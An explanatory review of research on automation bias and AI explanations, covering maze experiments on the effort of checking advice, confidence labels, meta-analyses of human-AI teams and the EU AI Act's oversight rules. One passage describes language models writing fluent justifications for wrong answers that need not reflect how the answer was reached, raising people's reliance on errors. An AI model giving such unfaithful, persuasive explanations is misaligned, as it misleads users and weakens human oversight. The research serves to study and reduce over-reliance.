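Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time, checking always gives the right answer, and a right answer is worth 10 cents. Checking is then worth up to 2 cents of effort. If solving a large maze by hand feels like 10 cents' worth of work, people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. If the AI draws its route and following it takes only 1 cent's worth of work, they will check it. But when a maze is so small that solving it by hand takes 1 cent's worth of work, the drawing makes no difference.

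Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes of this kind in five studies with 731 people. In the first, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its route. Showing the route did not reduce over-reliance in the small or medium mazes but did in the largest, where it also made people more accurate. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the account did not predict exactly how hard a task had to be for an explanation to help.

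In the later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a right answer earned more money. People placed a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes. Together, these results are good evidence that following wrong advice can result from weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit of being right. Moray had made a similar point about complacency.

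However, the mazes were unusually well suited to explanation, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, and anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. With highlighted words in a review, a reader may find the words persuasive but still have to read the whole review to learn whether the AI is right. The account plausibly explains why explanations failed in earlier experiments, but nobody had measured how much effort checking took in those tasks.

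Making advice easy to check also won't help someone who sees the contrary evidence and dismisses it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call this strong automation bias, and use "weak" for cases where people never consult the evidence. Skitka had made the same distinction in her NASA research. The 2026 paper cites her work and proposes tools that add friction to using an aid, much as the slower designs in the meal experiment did.

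### The case for explanations

Most of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps an ordinary user catch an error in a single recommendation. The evidence is better for some other uses of explanations.

Explanations can help people find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In the LIME experiments, people without technical training identified words that a classifier should ignore. Each took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds the classifiers worked much better on new data. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Experts became suspicious because they could see this relationship in the model. In the housing experiments, the researchers themselves used the visible weights to work out that an extra bathroom would mislead the model.

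A developer looking for faults can spend an hour on one strange pattern because correcting it may improve thousands of predictions, while a user with a queue of cases gains only one better decision from the same effort. This difference fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. It may also explain why the method that exposed the snow-detecting classifier did little for people judging beer reviews.

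Explanations can also serve purposes other than accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a court or regulator may need to know whether a model uses race or a substitute for it. Someone refused a loan may want to know why, even if the reason doesn't help the bank make better decisions. People might also be more willing to use simple models, which would be a benefit because these models improved people's estimates about as much as the others did in the housing experiments.

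The main argument against explanations is that they can reassure people without helping them. Bansal and colleagues worry especially about decisions that need a human for moral or legal reasons. If an explanation makes a doctor more likely to agree with the computer whether or not the computer is right, the doctor's approval provides less protection than it seems.

### Reviews and experiments since 2024

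*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Compared with that better partner, the combination tended to be less accurate when the AI was better and more accurate when the person was. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This average covers many kinds of explanation, so it doesn't rule out a benefit where the AI's advice is easy to check.

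Confidence scores have worked better, but only when they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI conference, 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

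Everyone used the same AI, so the experiment compared results between puzzles. The AI's stated confidence matched whether its answer was right in eight puzzles and was misleading in seven, so across the whole set it was almost useless for judging the AI's accuracy. Anyone who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would do well on the eight and badly on the seven. The experiment therefore shows that people act on an AI's stated confidence, and that this can hurt their results. People might learn to disregard stated confidence that was consistently wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

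The study also measured both mistakes, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Its opening paragraph cites research on both automation bias (Goddard's reviews) and algorithm aversion (Dietvorst and colleagues). Fregosi and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a person ended up right despite wrong advice, or used right advice to correct a wrong answer. When the person and the AI had agreed from the start, reliance was appropriate if the person became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 47% of cases with a suitable label and 25% with a misleading one. Rejecting good advice was a particular problem when the AI's stated confidence was low. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the study's ratio of rejecting right advice to accepting it was about 6.

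Language models have made the problem of persuasive explanations harder, because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The justification also need not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had with the older models. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

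The effort of checking may explain this difference. A fluent explanation is easy to read but hard to verify, whereas readers can look up a cited source and can spot a contradiction from the text alone. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the explanations they give for their remaining wrong answers may also contain fewer contradictions.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the flight crews whom Skitka and colleagues had taught about these errors still made many of them. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard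 or override it, but they need time to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when an unreasonable workload leaves operators no chance to check, their errors should not count as automation bias. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
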